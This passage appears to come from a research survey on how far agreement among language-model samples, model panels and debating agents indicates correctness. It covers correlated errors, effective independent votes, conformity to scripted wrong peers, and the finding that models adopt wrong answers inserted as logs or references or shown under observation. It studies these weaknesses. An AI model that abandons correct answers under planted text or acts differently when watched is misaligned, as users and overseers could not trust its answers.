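The probe was a small neural network trained on the model's hidden state at the last token of the answer. It did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, but still did well above chance. The hidden states therefore carried information about correctness that repeated sampling did not reveal. The model may not have represented the answer as false, however, because a probe trained on labelled answers can also pick up topics or phrasings that tend to go with mistakes. The lower scores on the other question set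 suggest that some of what the probe learned was specific to one set.

To improve detection, Tan and colleagues passed the question and the first model's answer to a second model, called the verifier, and trained another probe on the verifier's hidden states. This cross-model probe combines the two error scores:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the verifier

They chose the weight λ on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when training and test questions came from the same set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different sets.

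Part of the gain comes from using a stronger model. When Qwen2.5-72B served as verifier for answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, so the combined score gave no weight to the original model. That score reached 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the original model's probe. Two verifiers with only 3 billion parameters each did slightly worse on their own than the original probe, but they raised the combined score to 0.84 and 0.85. Their hidden states must have held some information that the original model's probe lacked.

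### Newer models

Later studies find the same kind of error in more capable models, though its frequency varies widely. In the finance study, 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. About 90% of all answers were that consistent, so if consistency were unrelated to accuracy, about 90% of the wrong answers would have been too, rather than 60%. But these errors persisted when the options were reordered, the question was translated or irrelevant material was added, which is a harder test than plain resampling.

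Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five samples for each of 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave five identical answers on 89–95% of the questions. Ku concludes that the models' errors are deterministic, but many wrong first answers were not consistently repeated. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and the majority vote corrected 18 of them without changing any correct answer to a wrong one. For DeepSeek-R1, the vote corrected nine of about 30. Most of the errors left after the vote were repeated ones.

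Agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. In Ding's study, 53 participants from a graduate course drew 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59 across conditions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

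Ding's smaller follow-up used ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent model in its family, but its consistent answers were not the most reliable. Agreement of 80% means little without a measured error rate at that level for the same model and kind of question.

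Shen and Yao examined the wrong answers among 20 samples per question. When the majority was wrong, the incorrect samples tended to share one answer, and on many questions they all did. Larger models and reasoning-oriented models showed this tendency more strongly. In terms of the truth margin, κ rises with *p*, so a stronger model fails on fewer questions, but voting is less likely to correct the failures that remain.

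### Effective independent votes

Agreement among several voters counts for less if they tend to make the same mistakes. The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if voter *i* is wrong on a question and 0 otherwise. Across questions, suppose each *e*ᵢ has variance σ², and every pair of voters has error correlation ρ. The average error of *n* voters then has variance

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

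The average of *m* independent voters has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective independent votes:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A panel of *n* votes is worth *n* independent votes if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and only one if ρ is 1. For any ρ above 0, the number of independent votes it is worth cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.25 the limit is four, however large the panel.

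The formula also applies to repeated samples from one model. Separate runs on a single question are independent, but their errors are correlated when measured over many questions, because the model errs more often on some questions than on others. If *q* is the model's error rate on a question and *q̄* is the mean of *q* over all questions, then ρ equals the variance of *q* divided by *q̄*(1 − *q̄*). Suppose a model errs in 10% of runs on half the questions and in 50% on the other half. Then ρ is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, and ten samples are equivalent to about 3.7 independent votes. If the model always errs on some questions and never on the others, ρ is 1 and extra samples add nothing.

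The number of effective votes is an average over a set of questions. It describes the variance of the error rate, not the probability that a particular unanimous answer is right. It also assumes a fixed correlation, but agents that read one another's answers can become more correlated as they debate.

### A panel of nine models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these quantities for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

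The mean error correlation over the 36 pairs of models was 0.391. The formula gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

effective votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. A second estimate, which does not assume that all pairs are equally correlated, gave 2.16. At this correlation, no number of additional models could raise the figure above about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. To estimate how accurate the vote would have been if the models had erred independently, Kohli first estimated how often each model confused each label with each other label, separately for three levels of human disagreement. He then simulated nine independent votes using those rates. The simulated accuracy was about 94%, 22 points above the real result. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. Weighting the models by their accuracy,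 which requires the correct labels, reached 72.2%.

All nine models gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was correct on 290 (90.9%) and wrong on 29 (9.1%). If the models' errors were independent, the error rate on unanimous votes would be about 0.02%. On another 22 pairs, every model was wrong, but the models split between the two wrong labels. A unanimous vote was still much better evidence than a divided one, since accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one model disagreed.

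Some of these errors are debatable, since an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer on the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Results were similar on two more sets of sentence problems and a test of choosing the better of two chatbot responses, where the panel was worth between 1.99 and 2.48 votes. Rewording the prompt and raising the temperature changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason before answering lowered the figure to 1.94.

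Models from different developers were only slightly more independent than models from the same one. The correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

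Tan and colleagues' figures seem to conflict with this, but their criterion is demanding. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. To count, the second model has to be wrong, choose the same wrong answer and repeat it in every sample, and open trivia questions allow far more wrong answers than a choice among three labels. Ding counted only questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong, and found that they chose the same wrong option on 50–71% of them, compared with 27–38% expected by chance. Each comparison included only 12 to 15 questions.

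### Why samples agree

Vote counts can show that a model's answers are concentrated, and error correlations can show that models fail on the same questions, but neither identifies the cause. To find it, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the agreement changes too.

Ding shuffled the order of the answer options on 48 questions. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, although the small sample leaves the size of the drop uncertain. Its majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the full GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Fifty samples that all answer "B" may therefore reflect position bias as well as a judgement about content.

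Position cannot explain everything. In the finance study, the repeated errors included many that survived reordering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, examined another possible cause, the reasoning that a model writes before answering. Two Qwen3 models can run with or without this reasoning on the same weights, so any difference must come from the mode. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match:

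*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of wrong samples and *n*ₐ is the number that give wrong answer *a*. If five of six wrong samples give B and one gives C, the index is 20/30, or 0.67.

Reasoning raised this index in all ten comparisons across five sets of problems, by a median of 0.13. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 in the smaller model. Wrong answers spread evenly over three options would give 0.33. The index also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so the increase can't be due only to a change in which problems it got wrong. Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 37% to 14%, and the benefit of voting, relative to the room for improvement, stayed about the same on the main mathematics set.

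One possible explanation is that the model settles on an answer early and then elaborates it in its reasoning. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer and then for one with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% of cases on a broad knowledge test and in 62% on a set of puzzles about short stories. These results fit an early preference that reasoning fails to overturn, but they would fit equally well if a misleading question led two separate attempts to the same mistake.

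The panel results are ambiguous in a similar way. Kohli tested whether shared difficulty could explain the observed correlation by shuffling each model's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement. The shuffled data had a mean correlation of only 0.06. But difficulty for people may be a poor guide to difficulty for language models, since sentences that mislead all nine models may give people no trouble. Common training data, similar training methods and a shared shortcut could each produce the same errors. Similarity measures that use answer probabilities record more than whether each answer was right or wrong, but they don't identify the cause either.

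When two agents are copies of one model, repeated sampling can detect one of the two kinds of latent disagreement, a difference in how strongly they favour A. Twenty fresh samples from each agent's context will usually reveal this difference if it is large. Sampling cannot detect the other kind, an unstated premise that favours B, if the premise leaves the answer probabilities unchanged.

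## Experiments on debate and peer pressure

Agents in a debate see one another's answers, unlike the models in a voting panel, so by the final count one agent's vote may partly repeat another's. Batra and colleagues measured how reading peers' answers affects each agent's answer and the group's vote, compared with the reflection control.

Their 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral and political judgement, and safety in equal numbers. Of these, 1,700 have reference answers. The other 700 include questions such as whether legislators should face term limits, where a changed answer shows influence but can't be counted as a correction or an error. Claude Opus 5 wrote 610 of the questions, and the researchers report no independent human check of its reference answers. Each debate used three copies of one open-weight model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) and ran for three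 rounds, or for twelve on a subset of 600 questions.

### Answers that change before any reasoning

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' messages usually writes an argument for the new one. Batra and colleagues tested whether the argument produced the change. For every multiple-choice response whose final answer differed from the agent's previous one, they went back to the point where the agent had read the round's messages but had written nothing, and forced an answer there. The table gives the share of these responses in which the forced answer already matched the final one.

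| Model and text before the forced answer | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, nothing added | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama, nothing added | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma, nothing added | 48.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen, neutral filler | 62.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, reasoning about another question | 52.6% | 48.0% |

A low rate is expected under reflection. Nothing new has entered the context, so the most probable immediate answer is usually the old one, and the comparison covers only cases in which the agent later dropped that answer. The higher rate in debate shows that the peers' messages had already shifted the immediate answer. When agents kept their answer, the forced answer matched it in 97–99% of cases in both conditions.

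The filler, one neutral sentence repeated to the length of the agent's own reasoning, left the gap intact. Reasoning about a different question nearly closed it, which the researchers take as evidence that arbitrary reasoning-like text does not preserve the effect. But the gap closed mainly because the rate under reflection more than doubled, while the rate in debate fell by only 13 points. Many of the benchmark's questions have two options, so any forced answer other than the old one must match the new one. Unrelated reasoning may weaken the old answer's influence, which would push both rates towards one half.

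The forced answer also failed to predict a third of Qwen's changes and about half of those in the other two models. Even where it did predict the change, the agent may have had a good reason for it, because peers' messages often contain a full argument, which the model processes as it reads. The experiment shows that an agent's own written reasoning often comes too late to explain its new answer, but not that the agent ignored its peers' reasoning.

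### What in a message moves the answer

Batra and colleagues separated the effect of a peer's answer from that of its reasoning by showing agents the complete messages, only the final-answer lines, everything except those lines, or no messages. They measured the log-odds of the peer's answer against the agent's previous answer. In Qwen, the answer alone added 0.59 (multiplying the odds by about 1.8), the reasoning alone added 1.31 (about 3.7), and the complete message added 1.95 (about 7). Reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the answer-only and reasoning-only effects in Qwen, and 60% in Gemma.

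In Qwen, the sum of the two effects almost exactly equaled the effect of the complete message. In Llama the sum was 0.69 too small, and in Gemma it was 0.43 too large. Cutting the final-answer line does not always remove the answer, since a paragraph that argues for B usually makes it obvious that the answer is B. Some of the larger effect of reasoning may therefore come from models copying the conclusion.

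In Qwen, labelling a response as the agent's own also raised its log-odds by 0.75, more than a peer's bare answer did. The usual debate prompt therefore biases the agent toward its previous answer even without any arguments.

The effect of describing the peer varied with the model and the description. A peer's status could be read from Qwen's hidden states (AUROC 0.85) but barely changed the model's answer. Calling the peer a professor shifted the log-odds by only 0.01 in Llama but by 0.79 in Gemma, enough to double the odds. Describing the peer's track record as strong rather than poor had a larger effect than status in every model, up to 1.91 in Gemma. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

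To test the effect of these descriptions, the researchers then replaced the last-layer hidden state just before the answer with the one from a run that described the peer differently. Changing the peer's track record alters the hidden state more than changing its status does, so they rescaled the two differences to the same length. Track record still had 3.7 times the effect of status on the answer in Qwen, 14.3 times in Llama and 1.4 times in Gemma. Equally large differences between hidden states can therefore have very different effects on the answer.

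In a last set of interventions, Batra and colleagues traced how messages reach the answer. When they blocked every later position from attending to the disagreeing peers' messages, the messages lost all their effect in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% of it in Qwen. In 24 of its 32 layers, Qwen carries context forward in a running summary rather than through attention, so those layers have no attention links to block. Blocking only the position where the model picks its letter removed at most about 30% of the effect, because most of the influence first enters the hidden states at positions between the messages and that one. In a test across pairs of different models, writing the sender's hidden state into the receiver in place of the sender's message reproduced at most about 11% of the message's effect.

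### What debate does to the vote

After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was slightly more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers. The gain was 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 for Llama, where the interval includes zero. These figures cover only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer. Without that restriction, the gain appears to be about three points, because unreadable first answers count against the initial vote.

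Unanimous errors were more common under debate than under reflection in all three models. They rose from 6.6% to 9.8% of questions in Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% in Llama, and by 3.6 percentage points in Gemma. When the first vote was wrong, all agents in Qwen and Llama ended on that same wrong answer 76% of the time under debate, compared with 54% and 43% under reflection. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous adopted the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases.

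On questions where the agents first disagreed, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective independent votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. The debate figure is low partly because 94–99% of the debating groups were unanimous by then, and agents that always agree are always right or wrong together. Their agreement therefore does not amount to three separate confirmations. Debate may still lead agents to a better answer than any of them would have reached alone, but here it improved accuracy by about one point at most.

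Debate also removes nearly all the disagreement that could help people decide which answers to check. Across all 600 questions in the longer runs, 99.3% of Qwen's groups agreed after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 83.6% under reflection.

Two other experiments found no advantage for debate over revising alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten copies of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics and science questions. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as isolated self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy. In the worst case, the vote produced a wrong answer on 32% of questions even though some agent had given the correct one. But the researchers cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which left little room for a persuasive argument.

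In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Their first majority vote was right 76.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.35% when the agents reconsidered alone, and to the same figure when they read their peers' full reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong.

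### Conformity in 23 models

Real debates mix good and bad messages, so researchers who want to measure conformity often script the peers' messages. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters this way. Each model first answered alone. On the questions it got right, it then answered again after seeing peers assert a wrong answer. The table shows how often it switched to that answer on MMLU (broad multiple-choice knowledge), GPQA (hard science) and SimpleQA (factual recall without options).

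| Peer answers shown | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who express certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When models abandoned their answers under a unanimous wrong majority, they switched to the peers' answer 84–89% of the time. Random switching on a four-option question would match the peers a third of the time. Peers were less influential when they expressed certainty, and giving a one-line reason increased their influence by at most about three points.

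Some of the correct first answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to change. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that models had kept after seeing one peer's wrong answer. With four wrong peers, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

The averages cover a very wide range of conformity rates, from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU. More accurate models conformed less, but the number of active parameters made no difference. Models also conformed more on subjects where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across MMLU's 57 subjects.

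An agent that ignores its peers also ignores their corrections, so low conformity is not always good. When models answered wrongly and their peers were right, the models switched to the correct answer 59.6% of the time on MMLU and 94.3% on SimpleQA. With the most effective published prompt against conformity, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers but accepted 15.3 points fewer of their peers' corrections.

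Newer models discussing opinions changed their answers much less. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran committees of two or three agents on 50 political and social questions, using GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Depending on the committee, agents said they strongly agreed with a peer in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions, but in 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet an agent's first and last choices matched in 92–97% of comparisons. An agent that writes "I strongly agree" may be following an instruction about tone while its answer stays the same. Because Qian used different models and questions from Hussain and Nielbo, the difference in results doesn't show that newer models resist pressure better.

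### The same answer without a speaker

A scripted peer-pressure prompt both introduces other speakers and puts a wrong answer into the context. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by removing the speakers. They asked a question, inserted six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, and asked again under greedy decoding. They tested six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven question sets.

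| Text before the second answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is B", no speaker | 66.5% |
| "Person 1: The answer is B", and so on | 57.4% |
| Named peers in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

A benchmark that used only the numbered-person prompt would have measured 57% conformity, although the same assertions had more effect when attributed to no one. Only the expert panel clearly raised the rate, by 12.9 points, and this increase shrank to 2.1 points when the researchers hid the answer options. The large effect without a speaker persisted when they hid the options and when they paraphrased the lines. Six correct lines without a speaker also corrected 63.1% of wrong answers.

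Hu and Qu's best evidence that the effect doesn't require a speaker comes from placing the wrong answer in other kinds of text, since a model might take a bare "The answer is B" as a statement by the user. The wrong answer overturned 67.7% of correct answers when presented as a corrupted log and 80.4% when presented as a retrieved reference. In a separate test on two of the models, the rate was 52.0% when the lines were introduced as an unrelated random string, compared with 85–99% when the introduction named a person, a database, an expert or a reference. The models responded more strongly to text that looked like evidence, whether or not it came from a person.

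More speakers did not always mean more pressure either. In another test on two models, a single anonymous line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while a single named speaker overturned 51.3%. Six copies of the anonymous line overturned 74.7%, and six different speakers overturned 62.7%. A model that yields to six agreeing peers has therefore not necessarily treated them as six separate opinions.

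These results change how a peer-pressure rate should be interpreted. Hu and Qu recommend reporting four quantities: how often answers change when the question is simply repeated, when the answer appears without a speaker, and when it appears with a named source, plus the difference between the last two rates, which is the only one of the four that measures the effect of the source. Hussain and Nielbo had no condition without a speaker, so we can't tell how much of their 22.8% is social. Subtracting 66.5% from it would not be valid, because Hu and Qu used smaller models, more lines and the wrong answer that each model already found most plausible.

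Social labels can still change how often models follow a majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 12 open models followed an unlabelled wrong majority 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the majority belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it belonged to another. The groups were based on whether members were humans or AI systems, on model family, or on an arbitrary blue or green label. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

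*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* tested whether models conform more when they are observed. Models voted on whether to display a banana or an apple, after learning that two or more peers wanted the other fruit. Four of six models followed the peers more often when told that everyone would see their vote than when promised anonymity. Whether a vote is public has no bearing on which fruit is the better choice, so information from the peers can't explain the difference. The models may have learned from human text how people behave when others are watching, so the result is not evidence that they want to be accepted.

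### Persuasion and copying

Debate is supposed to change agents' answers. If one agent spots a mistake and another drops its answer as a result, the debate has worked, even though their votes are no longer independent. Neither a conformity rate measured only when peers are wrong nor a count of effective votes captures this benefit.

There is evidence that agents do more than follow their peers. Hao and colleagues showed agents only their peers' answers. After adjusting for how many peers shared an agent's first answer, agents that were initially wrong and had a correct peer switched to the correct answer 33% of the time, while agents that were initially right switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. The exchange therefore favoured correct answers even without arguments, perhaps because seeing a different answer prompts the model to work through the question again.

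Hussain and Nielbo found a clearer sign that models can tell good advice from bad when they asked the models to reason before answering. In mathematics and the physical sciences, reasoning raised the share of correct answers that models kept when their peers were wrong from 70.7% to 77.9%, and the share of wrong answers that they corrected when their peers were right from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither share clearly changed on subjects that depend on recall, where models could not work out the answer for themselves.

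To isolate the effect of reasons, Hao and colleagues ran three versions of the second round from the same first answers. Agents either reconsidered alone, saw their peers' answers, or saw those answers with full reasoning. On questions where the agents had disagreed, 37% of answers changed when agents reconsidered alone. Of the remaining answers, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw its peers' answers without the reasoning. Another 487 changed to a peer's answer only when the agent also saw the reasoning.

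Those 487 are the best candidates for persuasion, but 34% of them went from right to wrong, 30% from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Some may also have changed by chance. In a check on another question set, identical first-round prompts gave different answers in 22% of comparisons, even at temperature 0.

The researchers also held a peer's wrong answer fixed and varied the text around it, using cases they had selected because GPT-4o seemed susceptible. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it appeared alone, 78.2% when it came with generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible but false argument about the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus also adopted the answer more often with the specific argument than with generic text, by 25 and 18 percentage points. The content of the text therefore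 matters, although the specific arguments were also longer. But a bad argument that persuades a model would raise the reasoning share in Batra and colleagues' measurements just as a good one would.

The most direct test of copying keeps the reasoning and changes the conclusion. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs in which one agent passes a draft to another that has its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database schema. Across five receiving models and five benchmarks, the draft overturned 11.1% of the answers that the receiver usually got right from the evidence alone, and up to 32% for a single combination of model and benchmark. In 77 of the 82 overturned answers that the researchers examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the draft.

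They then edited only the draft's final-answer line and the one sentence that stated its conclusion. A receiver that followed the reasoning should have noticed that it no longer supported the stated answer. Yet the edit changed the receiver's accuracy significantly in four of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the effect varied between models and tasks. This is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show how common copying is. Relabelling the draft as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, which fits Hu and Qu's finding that an answer can have an effect without being attributed to a speaker.

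The forced answer cannot show whether an agent has understood an argument or picked up only its conclusion, since in either case the agent may switch before writing a word. Hu and Qu's condition without a speaker isolates the effect of a bare answer, but includes no argument that could persuade. Hao and colleagues' comparison can show that reasons have some additional effect, but not that the agent followed them. Even Gong and colleagues' edit, which can reveal when an agent copies a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning, cannot confirm that an agent has understood a sound argument.

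Researchers could test for understanding by giving the agent a new problem that requires the same step, without the transcript. In the gem puzzle described earlier, the first agent ended with its peer's total of 595. If it could then solve a puzzle with different numbers that it had failed before the debate, persuasion would be a reasonable explanation for its final answer. Without the transcript, the agent would still need the lesson in its context, because reading a debate does not change a model's parameters.

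## Reasons and confidential answers behind the same conclusion

Most agents write out their reasons before answering, and a researcher can also ask for a second answer that the agent's peers will not see. Agents that vote the same way may differ in either one. Suppose three agents all recommend atropine for a patient with a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. The vote is unanimous and correct, but the three explanations contradict one another. Wang and Yang (2026) use this example in *The Consistency Illusion* to introduce a measure of whether agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons.

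### Comparing reasons step by step

The measure, Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment (CARA), covers only the agents that voted for the majority answer, and it needs at least two of them. It works as follows:

1. Software splits each response into steps at numbered items or bullet points or, if there are none, at sentences. It drops the final-answer line and any step shorter than 20 characters.
2. A classifier compares every step of one agent with every step of another. If it puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.7, the pair of steps scores −1.
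3. Otherwise, an encoder (a separate model that turns text into a vector, called an embedding) processes both steps. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.
4. Each step keeps only its best score against the other agent's steps. The score for two agents is the average of these best matches, taken in both directions:

score(*i*, *j*) = ½ × (mean best match of *i*'s steps in *j* + mean best match of *j*'s steps in *i*)

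The last steps average this over all pairs of agents and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The separate check for contradictions is necessary because negating a sentence changes its embedding only slightly. For example, "The drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug does not raise blood pressure" have similar embeddings.

Best matching lets agents present the same steps in a different order, but it also hides contradictions. If one agent writes that blood vessels tighten in shock and another writes that they relax, the pair scores −1. But if the first step also scores 0.8 against a neighbouring sentence about shock, only the 0.8 counts. Wang and Yang therefore also report the average similarity and the contradiction rate, which is the share of best-matched steps that the classifier flags. On one question set, the contradiction rate before debate was 10.4%, yet the combined score was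 0.895, close to the 0.90 that similarity alone would give.

### Fewer contradictions and less similarity

Wang and Yang ran three copies of Qwen2.5-72B through one round of debate on 500 four-option medical exam questions from MedQA and 499 questions with three to ten options from MedThink-Bench. They compared ordinary debate with their own version, the Grounded Debate Protocol.

| Responses | Similarity, MedQA | Contradictions, MedQA | Similarity, MedThink | Contradictions, MedThink |
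|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before debate | 0.801 | 10.4% | 0.801 | 14.4% |
| Ordinary, after debate | 0.787 | 3.5% | 0.769 | 5.4% |
| Grounded, before debate | 0.835 | 11.7% | 0.836 | 13.7% |
| Grounded, after debate | 0.912 | 9.8% | 0.914 | 12.7% |

Ordinary debate reduced contradictions between the agents' reasoning, but it also made their reasoning less similar, whereas reconciliation should have made it more similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion and suggest that agents delete disputed steps without replacing them with shared ones. Debate had a negligible effect on the combined score on MedQA (0.892, compared with 0.895 for agents that voted without debating) and a small but clear one on MedThink-Bench (0.881, compared with 0.895). The effect was larger in a test of Llama-3.3-70B on 100 MedThink-Bench questions.

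Debate also changed which questions Wang and Yang could score. They excluded questions on which no two agents gave the same answer. These made up 15.2% of MedQA questions and 14.2% of MedThink-Bench questions after ordinary debate, up from 0.4% and 5.6% before it. If every excluded question had a contradiction rate of 100%, the result would reverse, and debate would produce more contradictions than independent voting (18.2% against 10.8% on MedQA and 18.8% against 16.1% on MedThink-Bench). That assumption is extreme, and the result reverses only if the rate exceeds roughly 50% on the excluded MedQA questions and roughly 80% on the excluded MedThink-Bench questions.

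The exclusions are puzzling because nearly all of Batra and colleagues' groups became unanimous when they debated. Some questions may have been excluded because the agents wrote no reasoning, rather than because they disagreed. Wang and Yang compared agents' reasoning steps with an expert's on MedThink-Bench. They could not score 35 questions after ordinary debate because the responses contained no steps, but they could score every question under the other conditions.

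Differences between the prompts could explain both declines. In the first round, the user's message tells agents to think step by step. In the revision round of ordinary debate, it only tells them to use the other responses and provide an answer, although the system prompt still mentions step-by-step reasoning. Agents may therefore write shorter responses when they revise, with fewer steps that could contradict or match a peer's, even if they would still explain the case the same way when asked. A reflection control with the same revision prompt would test this, but the comparison group here voted once and never revised.

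### Making agents name their grounds

The Grounded Debate Protocol changes only the prompts. For each step, an agent must write a claim and a ground, which is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim. In the debate round, it must also agree with, disagree with or extend its peers' claims, and give a ground for any disagreement. Agents are instructed to change their answer only if they find a factual error in their own reasoning or receive a more compelling ground.

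Similarity then rose sharply during debate, but the format guarantees part of that rise. To agree with a peer's claim, an agent normally has to repeat it, and the repetition matches the original almost perfectly. Removing the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the responses reduced the protocol's advantage by only 6–10%, so these labels aren't the main cause, but the repeated content could still be.

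A comparison with experts avoids this problem because the experts did not write in the protocol's format. Agents that never debated covered 88.8% of the points experts considered necessary. Coverage was 80.2% after ordinary debate and 85.6% after grounded debate, so the protocol prevented much of the loss but did not improve on independent answers. Majority voting after grounded debate was also less accurate than independent voting, by 2.4 percentage points in Qwen on both question sets and 6 points in Llama, though no difference was statistically significant.

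The protocol may still help expose errors, because specific explanations contain claims that people can check. In one grounded debate about a patient in shock from blood loss, two of the three agents first wrote that blood vessel resistance falls, when it actually rises. Both corrected themselves within the same response and chose the right treatment.

### What a similarity score measures

Three medically trained raters used a five-point scale to judge 50 pairs of responses that gave the same answer. Their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the combined score. Inconsistency among the raters can't explain the low correlation, because their ratings correlated with one another at 0.93 to 0.99. Wang and Yang point to the narrow range of scores in the sample, from 0.76 to 0.98, which does limit the correlation. But the average rating was about 4.4, and a rating of 4 meant the same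 core reasoning and key facts. By the raters' standard, most agents that agreed on the answer also reasoned alike.

A second check used GPT-4o as the rater and included 30 pairs of agents with different answers. Those pairs had embedding similarities between 0.83 and 0.95, which covers nearly the entire range of averages in the debate experiment, but GPT-4o rated them only 2 or 3 out of 5. Two medical explanations of one case share so much vocabulary that their embeddings are close even when they lead to different treatments. So a similarity of 0.9 doesn't show that two agents reasoned alike, and a drop of 0.01 is hard to interpret.

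Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of measurement. Patel gave three copies of Qwen2.5-14B different roles (a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert) and embedded their reasoning on 100 school mathematics problems. The mean cosine similarity was 0.888, and Patel concluded that the agents were near-duplicates, whereas Wang and Yang worried that similarities of about 0.8 were falling. The two figures are not comparable, since one matches individual steps and the other compares whole texts, with different encoders. On a smaller set of the same problems, replacing Patel's encoder with another raised the similarity to 0.908.

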